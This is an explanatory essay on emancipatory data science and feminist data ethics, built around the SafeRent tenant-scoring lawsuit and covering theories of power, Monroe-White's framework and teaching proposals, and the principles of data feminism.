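# Emancipatory data science and feminist data ethics

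## What do power, emancipation and feminism mean in the ethics of data?

Emancipatory data science and feminist data ethics are two closely related approaches to the ethics of data and artificial intelligence (AI). Their supporters hold that the central moral question about a data system is who has power over it, and that good practice should move some of that power to the people the system describes and affects. The researcher Thema Monroe-White introduced the term "emancipatory data science" in 2021 for data work in which marginalised communities make the decisions about data concerning them. The best-known form of feminist data ethics is data feminism, which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out as seven principles in a 2020 book. Both approaches borrow most of their vocabulary from social theory and feminist philosophy, where words such as "power" and "emancipation" have narrower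 meanings than in everyday speech. A dispute over a rented apartment in Massachusetts illustrates these meanings.

### A tenant and her score

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman who works as a security guard, applied for an apartment in Malden, near Boston. She had a federal housing voucher for low-income tenants, so a public authority would pay much of her rent directly to the landlord. The building's managers screened applicants through SafeRent Solutions, a company that turns credit records, eviction records and other data into a score between 200 and 800. Louis scored 324 and needed 443, according to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). SafeRent's 11-page report did not explain how the company had calculated the score or weighed the factors behind it. Louis offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her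 rent on time or early for 16 years. The managers replied that they did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She ended up in a less desirable apartment that cost $200 more a month.

Much of this comes from one side of a lawsuit. In their *Amended complaint*, Louis, Douglas and the Community Action Agency of Somerville (2022) accused SafeRent of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants and against voucher-holders of every race. SafeRent agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and admitted no fault, as Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case*. The company still maintains that its scores comply with the law, and the settlement did not decide whether they do. Even without a ruling, it is clear that Louis could not inspect the calculation or get anyone to reconsider it.

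Job applicants can be in a similar position. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it reached them.

### Three senses of power

Theorists have argued for decades over what power is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) surveys the dispute. Some define power as power over someone. According to the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Steven Lukes instead held that A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way that runs against B's interests.

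On either definition, the managers had power over Louis, and so did SafeRent, which alone controlled the formula. People can have power over someone even when none of them accepts responsibility for the decision. The managers told Louis that the software had made the decision, although SafeRent's report indicated that the managers had set the passing score. Bedayn notes that SafeRent's lawyers told the court that the company only scored applicants and left the choice to landlords, but the judge did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the claims.

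The rival camp defines power as the capacity to act. Hanna Pitkin traced the word to the Latin *potere*, to be able, and Hannah Arendt described power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". The case of Monica Douglas, the second tenant in the lawsuit, illustrates the importance of acting in concert. Her score had also led to the rejection of her application, at a different building. She appealed alone, explaining that she had 26 years of good history with one landlord and that her one eviction happened because a landlord wanted the unit for a relative. The appeal failed. She then wrote a new appeal with City Life/Vida Urbana, a local housing group. Her rental history had not changed, but the managers eventually let her in because of the group's advocacy, according to the *Amended complaint*.

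In CalMatters' *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026), California renter Dillon Forst describes having his income verified for an apartment. He had been a licensed mortgage banker for eight years and could check the income calculations himself. An employee of the apartment complex acknowledged a calculation error, but the verification still dragged on, even after the couple had received an approval email and signed lease documents. This is one applicant's account, and Forst could not see what the software was doing, but it suggests that someone can understand a mistake and still be unable to get it corrected.

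Structural power is advantage and disadvantage produced by institutions and social arrangements, whatever any individual intends. The plaintiffs in Massachusetts cited figures from October 2021 that put the median credit score of white consumers at 725, of Hispanic consumers at 661 and of Black consumers at 612. They traced the gap to a long history of unequal wealth. A tenant score that leans on credit history carries the gap into housing, and nobody at SafeRent need have wished for that. Nor does the point depend on the score being inaccurate. A score could rank tenants correctly by their risk of missing rent and still pass an old disadvantage on to a new generation. (The plaintiffs also said that credit history is a poor guide to whether voucher-holders pay, since most of their rent comes from the state. That is a separate claim, and it needs separate evidence.)

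If good practice is to "move power", it matters what power is. Some liberal feminists have treated it as a good, like income, that society distributes unequally and should distribute better. The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected that power is a relation between people and exists only in what they do, so nobody can distribute it. She added that focusing on two parties, one with more power and one with less, hides the institutions that put them in those positions. Louis's case shows why Young's objection matters in practice. SafeRent's report reached her, so she had information in a limited sense, but it didn't help her because no one was obliged to answer her. Allen (2025), in *The power of feminist theory*, treats domination, resistance and solidarity as three connected forms of power, which fits the two tenants' stories better than treating power as a single quantity.

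### Emancipation

Emancipation means removing the arrangements that keep a group under the control of others, so that its members can decide for themselves. Kindness from those in control is not enough, because a sympathetic manager could have waived Louis's score and still left her just as dependent on the next manager's sympathy.

The idea entered social research largely through Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, his writings of the 1930s did much to give the Frankfurt School of critical theory its method. In *Traditional and Critical Theory*, Horkheimer (1937) began with the ordinary scientific idea of a theory as a few basic propositions and others derived from them, all open to correction by the facts. Such a theory can be used to predict what will happen under given conditions,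 and what will happen instead if one of them is removed. Horkheimer accepted this as a tool, but he objected that scholars took it for the whole nature of knowledge and so lost sight of what their science was doing in society. He argued that scholars belong to "the apparatus of society" and help to keep existing conditions going, whatever they privately believe about the value of their work.

Tenant scoring is traditional theory in this sense, since it predicts late rent from an applicant's debts and eviction record. An analyst can keep improving the prediction without asking why the landlord's risk is the problem to solve, or how applicants came to have such different records. Critical theorists ask these questions in order to change the conditions they are asking about. Horkheimer's argument does not show that any particular prediction is wrong, and it gives analysts no practical instructions.

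Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught adults to read, was more concerned with who does the thinking. In what he called the "banking" model of education, teachers deposit knowledge in students. The teacher thinks and chooses the content, while the students are "thought about" and adapt to content they had no say in. *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* describes the teacher as the subject of this process and the students as "mere objects". Louis was an object of knowledge in the same way. SafeRent chose which facts counted and what followed from them, and left no way for her record of paying rent, the thing she knew best, to be considered.

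In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, Freire (1970) wanted an education made "with, not for" oppressed people, in which they study the causes of their situation and act on what they find. He distrusted benefactors because what he called false generosity relieves suffering but preserves the order that produces it, which keeps the giver in a position to give. He was also wary of simply promoting oppressed people. He wrote that a peasant who becomes an overseer usually treats his old comrades worse than the owner did, because the overseer's job still demands it. Hiring Black or Hispanic analysts to run an unchanged tenant score would fail Freire's test for the same reason.

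Freire held that the oppressed must lead their own liberation, but also that oppression distorts their idea of liberation, so that peasants who ask for land may only want to become bosses themselves. An organiser who accepts both claims needs a way to tell when to follow people's stated wishes and when to argue with them. Freire's answer was dialogue, but this does not settle what to do when the dialogue ends in disagreement.

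The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright turned these ambitions into something closer to a research programme. In *Compass Points*, Wright (2006) defined emancipatory social science as the search for knowledge that helps people to challenge oppression and create the conditions for flourishing lives. Its three tasks are to diagnose the harm that existing institutions cause, work out alternatives, and explain how to achieve them. To diagnose harm, the researcher has to show that particular features of an institution produce it, as feminist studies of the labour market did when they traced women's lower standing to segregated jobs and to rules that penalise working mothers.

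Wright judged alternatives by three tests, each harder than the last. A desirable alternative fits our values. A viable one would keep producing its intended benefits once in place. Central planning was his example of a socialist ideal that failed this test, because its unintended effects defeated its purpose. An achievable alternative has a realistic strategy and enough people behind it. The same tests apply to the SafeRent settlement. For five years the company may not score voucher-holders or recommend that landlords accept or decline them, and an outside body must validate any new score. These terms were evidently achievable, since they were won through a lawsuit. Their viability depends on what landlords do without the score. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who has fought similar systems, warned in The Guardian that companies may find workarounds or build similar products for people not covered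 by a class action.

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that deliberate social change tends to bring more bad surprises than good ones, and that larger changes bring worse surprises. Wright (2012), in *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, rejected this pessimism but conceded that history offers too many examples to ignore it. He proposed studying "real utopias", alternatives that hold on to the ideal while facing trade-offs and unintended consequences. The same address treats choosing moral principles as a separate task, one of four. One of these principles is democracy, which holds that all people should have broadly equal access to the means of taking part in decisions that affect their lives. Emancipatory data science comes close to applying this principle to data.

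### The feminist concepts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feminist theorists criticise the subordination of people by gender, examine how it meets racism, class and other forms of subordination, and look for ways to resist. Intersectionality is the view that these forms of subordination act together, so nobody can understand them one at a time. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists in Boston, called them "interlocking" in a 1977 statement. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in a 1989 article, "Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex".

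Crenshaw's main example was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later cut jobs by seniority, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The court would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, and it did not consider that those women were white.

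The same blind spot can appear in a statistical audit. If a system receives 100 applicants from each of four groups and accepts 60 white women, 40 white men, 60 Black men and 40 Black women, it accepts half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find equal acceptance rates, even though the system accepts Black women at a rate one-third lower than white women.

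Intersectionality is also a claim about causes, which a table of subgroups cannot show. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the phrase "matrix of domination" for how a society organises these systems as a whole. In a later edition she divided it into four domains. The structural domain consists of laws and institutions, such as the housing and credit markets behind Louis's file. The disciplinary domain consists of the rules and routines that administer them, such as a cut-off of 443. The hegemonic domain consists of ideas that make the arrangement look natural, such as the idea that a credit score measures a person's reliability. The interpersonal domain consists of everyday contact, such as an email rejecting an appeal.

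Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in "Situated Knowledges" (1988) that all knowledge comes from a social position and is shaped by it. She called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She also rejected relativism, because treating all positions as equal is another way of not having one. She thought researchers should instead say where they stand and answer for it. SafeRent advertised its score as a measure of "lease performance risk", which is risk as a landlord sees it. Tenants collecting data on the same buildings might record unrepaired boilers and unfair evictions, and their data would be as factual and as partial as SafeRent's.

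Standpoint theory makes a further claim, which critics dispute. Nancy Hartsock argued in "The Feminist Standpoint" (1983) that people in subordinate positions can come to see features of a society that those above them have no need to notice. For Hartsock, a group achieves a standpoint through shared struggle and analysis, and nobody gets one simply by being poor or female. Housing advocates at the Community Action Agency of Somerville, for example, reported in the *Amended complaint* that they often met clients with excellent rental histories and unpaid debts, most often on store credit cards. An advocate who sees many such cases can notice a pattern that a rejected tenant who knows only their own case cannot. The pattern still needs checking against a wider sample, since the people who go to such an agency are those having trouble finding housing.

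The ethics of care starts from dependence, relationships and responsibility for particular people, whereas most moral theories start from impartial rules. Its founding text is Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Gilligan, a psychologist, compared how two eleven-year-olds answered a standard test question about whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Jake weighed life against property and said yes. Amy wondered what would become of the wife if her husband went to prison, and whether the couple could persuade the druggist to help. Jake's answer ranked higher on the usual scale of moral development. Gilligan thought that Amy was reasoning well about a different question, which was how to keep people who depend on one another from harm.

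Louis was looking after a granddaughter and had already given notice on her old home when the rejection came. A uniform cut-off makes both facts irrelevant. Someone reasoning from care would begin with them and ask who had a duty to respond. "You don't get the individual empathy from them", Louis told Bedayn about decisions based on numbers. However, the discretion that lets a manager show empathy also allows favouritism and prejudice, which uniform rules exist partly to prevent.

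### The more familiar approaches

Most writing on the ethics of AI starts from other ideas. Utilitarianism holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian would weigh the losses of tenants like Louis against whatever landlords and other tenants gain from screening. Principle-based ethics applies a short list of general requirements, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019 and found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. Responsible AI is the professional practice that tries to make systems fair, safe, transparent and accountable through bias tests, documentation, audits and review boards. A responsible-AI team at a screening company would probably compare scores across racial groups, explain each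 score to the applicant and let applicants appeal. These steps would have helped Louis, but the company would still have decided what to measure.

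## What is emancipatory data science, and how is it taught?

Thema Monroe-White introduced the term "emancipatory data science" in 2021 to highlight people who use their expertise to reduce the harm that data systems do to marginalised groups. *Emancipating data science for Black and Indigenous students* (Monroe-White, 2022) uses the 2021 paper's definition of emancipatory data science as data work that turns members of marginalised communities from the "object" of data science into its "subject", and in which those communities make the decisions about the data.

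Monroe-White, who teaches AI and innovation policy at George Mason University, uses the term "emancipatory data science" for two proposals. She wants communities to control data about themselves, and she wants more of their members to become data scientists. A company could hire a diverse team of analysts and still give the people in its data no control over it, so the evidence for a diverse workforce and the case for community control need to be considered separately.

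### What the definition covers

Monroe-White uses "object" and "subject" much as Freire did. To become subjects, tenants like Mary Louis would need to help decide what the scoring software measures and whether landlords should use it at all, not just receive an accurate score or a polite explanation.

The definition lists five questions about data (why, how, what, when and where) to be asked at every stage, from collection and management to analysis, interpretation and communication. Landlords and tenants would record different facts about the same building, so the purpose matters from the start. Someone also has to decide whether an eviction from nine years ago still counts, which buildings to include, and who sees the results. If a company invites tenants to comment only once a score is finished, it has already decided the score's purpose without them.

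Monroe-White wants these decisions made "by and for" the communities concerned, which are separate conditions. If a university team maps evictions for a tenants' union but chooses the methods itself, the work is for tenants, but they aren't making the decisions. A Black-owned company that sells tenant scores to landlords is run by members of a marginalised group, but it works for the landlords. Few existing data projects fully meet both conditions. The definition also leaves open who decides when members of a community disagree.

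### Harm, motive and method

Monroe-White draws on Redden, Brand and Terzieva, who define data harm as an adverse effect of using data that injures a person, an organisation or society, or sets back their interests. The definition includes harm from a system that works exactly as its designers intended. It is arguably too broad to settle a dispute, because a landlord who loses money after he stops using a tenant score has also suffered a setback. Monroe-White narrows it in practice by focusing on harms that reinforce racism in institutions such as courts and the police.

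More recently, she has looked for harm in the stories that language models write. According to the Royal Society's *Why diversity in science really matters* (2025), she and her colleagues gave models open-ended prompts like those a teacher might use to produce examples for a class. When they asked for a story about an American software developer mentoring a new employee, the developer was John and the newcomer was Priya, from a small village in India, who "had always dreamed of working in the US". The story contains no insult or factual error, but Monroe-White objects to the pattern across many stories, in which characters from minority groups are often missing and tend to be subordinate when they do appear.

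Monroe-White uses the term "equity ethic" to explain what motivates emancipatory data scientists. The education researchers Ebony McGee and Lydia Bentley used the phrase in 2017 for a principled concern for social justice and for people who suffer from inequality. Other studies that Monroe-White cites suggest that students of colour care more, on average, about using their work to help others. Researchers in this tradition think that people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to recognise it when it happens to others. Many individuals will not fit these generalisations. An equity ethic is a psychological trait, so an analyst can have it and still lack the authority to stop a harmful project.

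Monroe-White's criticism of methods comes from the sociologists Tukufu Zuberi and Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who introduced the term "White logic" in 2008. They meant that white supremacy had shaped both the techniques researchers use to analyse data and the reasoning they use to understand society. For example, an analyst might find that Black borrowers default more often and call this "the effect of race". Even if the arithmetic is correct, the phrase makes race sound like a property of the borrowers that causes default, when the cause may be lower inherited wealth or worse loan terms. Analysts of any race can make this mistake, so changing who does the analysis may not be enough to correct it.

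### Wells, Du Bois and the eugenicists

Monroe-White and other researchers in this field trace their approach to Black scholars and journalists of the late nineteenth century. In 1895 the journalist Ida B. Wells published *A Red Record*, which tabulated lynchings in the United States and the reasons the mobs gave. Defenders of lynching said that it punished Black men for raping white women. Wells took her figures from lists in the Chicago Tribune, a white-owned newspaper, so that her opponents could not accuse her of inventing them. For 1892 she counted 160 Black victims. The mobs had alleged rape in 46 cases and attempted rape in 11, together just over a third of the total. In other cases the alleged offence was "insulting women", or the list gave no cause. Even if every accusation had been true, the usual defence would not have accounted for most of the lynchings.

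Scholars call a collection like this a counter-archive, meaning records assembled to contest an official or dominant account. Wells made hers from existing reports, which she sorted by alleged cause to answer a question that most of the newspaper's readers had not asked.

W. E. B. Du Bois, a sociologist at Atlanta University, prepared hand-drawn charts with his students for the Paris Exposition of 1900. The charts showed Black Americans' landholding, property and literacy a generation after slavery. They showed change over time, which contradicted the idea that poverty was a fixed racial trait. One sheet, "The Georgia Negro", maps the routes of the slave trade, and Monroe-White offers it as a model for student projects today.

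Other statisticians of the period defended that idea. Francis Galton, who developed the concepts of correlation and regression, ranked races by inherited ability in *Hereditary Genius*. Karl Pearson, whose correlation coefficient students still learn, treated struggle between races as a source of progress. Ronald Fisher, who later developed the analysis of variance, published "Some Hopes of a Eugenist" in 1914. In the United States, prominent researchers used census and prison data to make flawed causal claims linking race to crime, according to *FAIR2*, a framework for dealing with discrimination in social data science.

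This history does not make correlation a racist technique. A formula can remain useful after people abandon the purpose it was invented for. Du Bois and his opponents relied on the same census counts but disagreed about which comparisons to make and what could explain the differences. An analyst who knows this has good reason to check explanations based on race with particular care, but not to abandon regression.

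The precedents also do not fit Monroe-White's definition perfectly. Wells and Du Bois were Black researchers who worked to benefit Black Americans, but the families whose property Du Bois charted did not choose his questions. Monroe-White treats both as exemplars, which suggests that in practice she accepts work by committed members of a community as well as work that the community directs. *The Wells-Du Bois Protocol for Machine Learning Bias* (2023) challenges the assumption that data science is neutral and is written for researchers who study charities and other non-profit organisations.

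### The extension to AI

Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence, an AI version of the framework, appeared in two papers at an education research conference in Los Angeles in April 2026. *Emancipatory Data Science & Artificial Intelligence* sets out four tenets: recognition, refusal, repair and reflection. A companion paper, *Teaching the Past to Build Equitable AI Futures with Emancipatory Artificial Intelligence*, describes how to teach the framework but lists only the first three tenets, so the framework may not be final.

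Recognition means identifying harms that AI systems already cause. Students might study a health-care algorithm that gives Black patients less help than equally sick white patients, or search results that demean Black women.

Refusal here mainly means rejecting accounts of AI that leave out history, which is narrower than deciding not to build or use a system. In the classroom, students use counter-archives to trace how science and the media have made Black women highly visible in some ways and invisible in others, then look at present-day bias as part of that history. *Emancipatory Data Science & Artificial Intelligence* also recommends refusing tools that ignore history, but does not explain how a teacher would identify one.

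In these papers, repair relies largely on examples of people who have used data to resist, such as Du Bois and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. Buolamwini found that facial-analysis software worked badly on darker-skinned women, and later started an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League. This is a modest sense of repair, since learning about Buolamwini does not compensate anyone an algorithm has harmed.

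Reflection means imagining different futures for AI, partly through Afrofuturism, a tradition of art and fiction that places Black people and cultures at the centre of the future. A class might use Afrofuturism to ask what a community would want from AI if it were not responding to a product made by someone else.

The framework combines these tenets with technical lessons on subjects such as backpropagation, the procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. Both papers are conceptual, and neither measures what students learn. Students who finish the course should be better at seeing where a dataset came from, but later research would need to test whether they go on to build less harmful systems.

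### Would a more representative workforce do less harm?

Monroe-White bases her case for changing the workforce partly on figures from the recruitment company Harnham on the American data industry in 2019. Women made up 27% of data scientists but 51% of the population, Latinx people 6% but 19%, and Black people 3% but 12%. Black women's share of undergraduate computing degrees also fell, from 5.1% in 1995 to 2.6% in 2014. These figures predate the boom in generative AI, so they are a weak guide to today's workforce.

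The shortage may be unfair to people who miss out on good careers. Monroe-White also argues that a mostly white and male workforce lets data harms continue, and that a more diverse one would better catch biased datasets and algorithms before release. She supports this with evidence from medicine and teaching, where the identity of the person providing the service can affect the result.

The best-known medical evidence comes from *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019), an experiment in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black men to Black or non-Black male doctors. Before the consultation, each man chose which preventive services he wanted, and he could change his choices after meeting the doctor. The two groups initially made similar choices. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, and the difference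 was greatest for invasive ones.

J-PAL's *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services* reports that 60% of men who saw a non-Black doctor had their body mass index measured, and that seeing a Black doctor raised this by 16 percentage points. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (2018) reports that uptake rose by 47% for diabetes screening and 72% for cholesterol screening. From these results, the researchers calculated that Black doctors could prevent 16 cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 a year, or 19% of the gap between Black and white men. This figure is projected from screening choices and depends on screening leading to effective treatment.

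The random assignment makes this strong evidence about doctors, but the timing of the effect limits how far it applies to data science. The difference appeared only after the men had met their doctors, so it probably came from something in the conversation, such as trust or better communication, and Louis never met the people who designed her score. The Oakland result may well apply to data work that involves personal contact, such as interviewing residents, asking for consent or explaining findings at a public meeting. It gives little reason to expect that a Black programmer working on a remote scoring system would produce different scores.

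In a more direct test, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to build an algorithm that predicts people's performance in mathematics from details on a job application. Most were taking an intensive university course, and the others were freelancers. The researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others data with realistic gaps in who was included. Some of those with the flawed data also received a reminder about bias, either alone or with a short technical guide to correcting it. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. To check for sex discrimination, the researchers also compared predictions for candidates who were identical except for gender.

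Flawed training data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, and engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias did no better. But they found that two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging those of two men. This supports mixed teams on grounds of accuracy, even if women do not write less biased code.

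The experiment is a limited test of Monroe-White's view. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latinx, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in their work. More importantly, the researchers had already made the decisions that communities would make under her definition. Every engineer received the same task, and none of them could look for other data or object to predicting applicants' mathematical ability from their biographies.

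People who choose their own questions may behave differently. *Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022), which Monroe-White co-wrote, examined 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 by first authors based in the United States. The team inferred gender mostly from authors' given names and race from surnames, using census data. They counted each author fractionally across racial groups. If 70% of people with a surname were Black and 30% were white, an author with that name counted as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a white one. They then used software to sort articles in health and the social sciences into topics based on the words they contained.

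Black authors appeared more often in research on racial discrimination and health disparities, Latinx authors in research on immigration, and women in research on gender-based violence and pregnancy. White authors were spread more evenly across topics. Using a scenario they called "coarse", Kozlowski and colleagues estimated that there would have been 29% more articles on public health and 26% more on gender-based violence if authors over the previous 40 years had matched the makeup of the 2010 population.

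Another problem with the estimate is that it assumes the additional scholars would have chosen the same topics as the existing members of their groups. The researchers suggest that white scholars have more freedom to choose. If so, a fairer system would probably give everyone else more freedom too, and some of the clustering by topic would disappear. The study also leaves out Native American authors, one of the groups Monroe-White most wants to recruit, because their numbers were too small for the method.

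According to the Royal Society profile, Monroe-White's work provides the strongest evidence yet that scientists' backgrounds influence both their research and the technology they build. The publication study supports the claim about research, but it shows a correlation and does not show why scholars choose their topics. It did not examine technology. Together with the programming experiment, it suggests that representation makes more difference when people can choose what to investigate than when an employer gives them a task and a dataset. Companies that want fairer predictions would therefore do well to improve their data as well as their hiring. To get the benefits Monroe-White hopes for, they would also have to let the new staff question a project's purpose.

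### In the classroom

Monroe-White's teaching proposal begins with students who have not chosen a technical subject. In 2017, only about 14% of bachelor's degrees earned by minority students were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. She argues that many minority students in other fields would be interested in data science if courses used data that mattered to them. Her "liberatory datasets" include records of slave voyages, a map of Indigenous territories and a database of lynchings. Teachers would use them to teach standard tools such as Python and SQL, along with the work of Black and Indigenous data scientists.

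She gives the example of a Black history or linguistics student who takes an introductory course and makes an interactive map of the Atlantic slave trade. The student could compare survival rates by ship and destination, and trace how people from particular parts of Africa shaped languages such as Haitian Creole. To make the map, the student has to clean, join and plot data, just as in an exercise on sales figures. But the map also raises the question of who kept the records, which sales figures might not. Many of the surviving records of these voyages come from the merchants and officials who ran the trade, and they list people as cargo. The student has to use them to give a different account from the one their keepers gave, as Wells did with the Chicago Tribune.

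This proposal can reduce data harm only if relevant datasets attract students, those students enter the profession, and they gain enough influence to change what their employers do. Monroe-White makes a reasonable case for the first step using research on culturally relevant teaching, but does not test it on a class of her own. The programming experiment gives some reason to doubt that the last step will happen without changes in the workplace.

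Funding is another constraint. The US National Science Foundation awarded Monroe-White $1 million for early-career research, according to George Mason University's *Schar School Welcomes Thema Monroe-White* (2024). She told the Royal Society that the Trump administration terminated two of her grants in May 2025. Programmes like hers depend heavily on public funding, so a change of government can end them before anyone has measured their results.

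At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Raechel Walker has tried a similar approach with high-school students and other young people. She calls it "liberatory computing" and bases it on five aims that the educator Aaliyah El-Amin set out for educating Black students: a sound racial identity, critical consciousness, a sense of obligation to others, an academic identity tied to liberation, and skills in activism. Walker objects that ordinary computing courses often present African American communities only as places where crime happens, for example in exercises on crime prediction.

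*Liberatory Computing* (Walker, 2025) describes two "data activism" programmes. In the earlier one, 12 high-school students of colour learned to use data science to support their own communities. In the later one, 24 students of African descent worked with community organisations from Greater Boston on projects that combined data analysis, mapping, interviews and art. Walker added the organisations partly to encourage "desire-based" research, which starts from what a community hopes for instead of treating it only as a collection of problems.

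Surveys before and after the programmes showed that students had become more aware of how data science can help address racism and had improved their advocacy skills. In interviews, students said the work had inspired them to continue with data activism. These results are encouraging, but they come from 36 young people in programmes designed to teach these attitudes. Some may already have been strongly interested in activism, and people often speak well of a course they enjoyed. The surveys do not show whether the students became better analysts than they would have in an ordinary course, or whether they later chose careers in data science. It would also help to know whether the Boston organisations used the work, since Monroe-White's definition covers benefits to communities as well as to students.

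Some university teachers instead try to change how all data scientists think, including those from privileged backgrounds. In *Reclaiming data science for just geographies*, van Geene, Goncalves and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for "critical data science" from a master's course they built up over five years. It draws on intersectionality and decolonial thought, which examines how colonial rule still affects what counts as knowledge. It also draws on reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own influence on research, and "radical transdisciplinarity", which gives knowledge from outside universities equal standing.

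Students ask five questions at each stage of a project: who is missing from the data, how the methods might reproduce inequality, who takes part in the work, how the work reflects existing power, and what their own position and motives are. The main example is flooding in Indonesia. A standard analysis might combine satellite images with official maps and conclude that 15% of a city is at risk. In the course, students compare the official maps with maps made by residents of informal settlements, and can find that areas marked "safe" flood repeatedly in the monsoon. They also examine how converting residents' maps to a standard format can erase customary forms of land ownership and hide flooding along small waterways and alleys.

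van Geene and colleagues say that objectivity in data science is impossible, but their flood example seems to depend on a fairly ordinary kind of objectivity. Either a street floods every year or it does not, and the residents' map is better than the government's because it gets this right. The more modest claim, that an analyst's position affects which facts they look for, is easier to defend and is all that the exercise needs.

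The framework is also less demanding than Monroe-White's definition. Its authors accept that some projects cannot involve the people in the data directly, for reasons such as confidentiality, and tell researchers to adapt participation to the circumstances. A student could answer all five questions thoughtfully and still make every decision alone. This makes the framework easier to use in a normal degree course, where nobody has arranged for a community to direct the coursework. The evidence for it is still its authors' teaching experience, since they report no measure of what students learned or how they worked afterwards.

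### Assistants for individual users

Another proposal that draws on Freire is a piece of software called the "emancipatory assistant". Gerald Kane, Amber Young, Ann Majchrzak and Sam Ransbotham imagine a future society called Informania, in which machine-learning systems monitor people and steer their behaviour. As Grant (2021) summarises in *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, they think machine learning tends to be oppressive even if nobody intends it, because it usually optimises results for a platform across millions of users, learns from data that may contain old biases, is hard to understand, and rarely takes account of users' feedback.

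One proposal is an AI assistant that represents an individual in dealings with automated systems. It would help users work out what they want and communicate it in a form the other system can use. A person changing careers could correct a recruitment system's assumption that their next job should resemble their last. A mortgage applicant could learn where the lender's interests conflict with their own and present their circumstances to get a better price. The assistant would also help users share different information with a spouse and an employer, and show them news from outside their usual reading.

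Freire wanted oppressed people to study their situation together, but an emancipatory assistant works for one person at a time. Such an assistant might have helped Louis present her rent record more convincingly, but the managers did not accept appeals. Monica Douglas got her apartment after a housing group took up her case. An assistant's help with negotiating is useful only if the other side is willing to negotiate. Kane and his colleagues recognise part of this problem, and suggest a certification body and audit committees to hold the newer systems to common standards.

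Grant also questions who would use the assistants. A survey in Norway, where almost everyone has internet access, found that awareness of algorithms was lowest among the least educated people. The people who would gain most from an assistant may therefore be the least likely to look for one. If better-off applicants used assistants to improve their applications and others did not, the gap between the two groups could widen.

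## What does data feminism ask of people who work with data?

Monroe-White's definition depends on who makes the decisions about data. Data feminism is broader and looser, with seven principles for anyone who collects, analyses or presents data. In late 2015 Catherine D'Ignazio, a former freelance programmer, and Lauren Klein, a literary scholar who had also worked in software, were separately preparing pieces on feminist data visualisation when a mutual friend put them in touch. They recount in *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* that they came to see a chart as the last step of a much longer process, and widened their subject to the whole process.

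D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) stress in *Data Feminism* that their subject is unequal power in general, of which gender is only one part. They count a project as feminist if its content (the topic), form (how it presents data to the senses) or process (who takes part in making it) challenges power. An eviction map that a university team made without consulting any tenants could qualify on its topic alone, but it would fail Monroe-White's test.

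### The seven principles

The first principle is to examine power, and it matters most before a project has a dataset. D'Ignazio and Klein use Collins's matrix of domination to look for the laws, routines and ideas behind an inequality. They warn of a "privilege hazard", in which people who benefit from an arrangement are badly placed to notice it. An analyst applying this principle would ask which facts nobody has collected and who would have wanted them.

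D'Ignazio and Klein's main example is childbirth in the United States. The tennis player Serena Williams nearly died after giving birth in 2017 and had to insist on the extra tests that led to a diagnosis. According to official figures, Black women were more than three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy or childbirth. A 2016 study found that Black women with college degrees had more severe complications than white women who had not finished high school. Yet in 2018 USA Today found that the country had no national system for tracking these complications, although it had long tracked heart attacks and hip replacements. D'Ignazio and Klein see this gap as a sign of whom the health system values. Cost or confusion over which agency was responsible might also explain it, though those problems had not prevented the tracking of hip replacements.

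*Data Feminism* defines feminism as including both a belief in equality and the work needed to bring it about, so its second principle is to challenge power. It suggests four ways to do this: collecting counterdata, analysing data with justice in view, imagining alternatives, and teaching. The book opens with a case from NASA's Langley Research Center, where Christine Darden, a Black mathematician, had noticed that men were promoted much faster than women. Gloria Champine, who worked in the centre's equal opportunity office, had been compiling statistics on gender and rank, which showed that women and men with the same degrees, publication records and performance reviews rose at very different rates. Champine showed a bar chart of the figures to the director of Darden's division, who was shocked, and Darden was promoted.

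D'Ignazio and Klein see a failure in this story too, because Darden's managers needed a chart before they would believe what she already knew. But by comparing equally qualified people, the chart ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, which her own account could not do.

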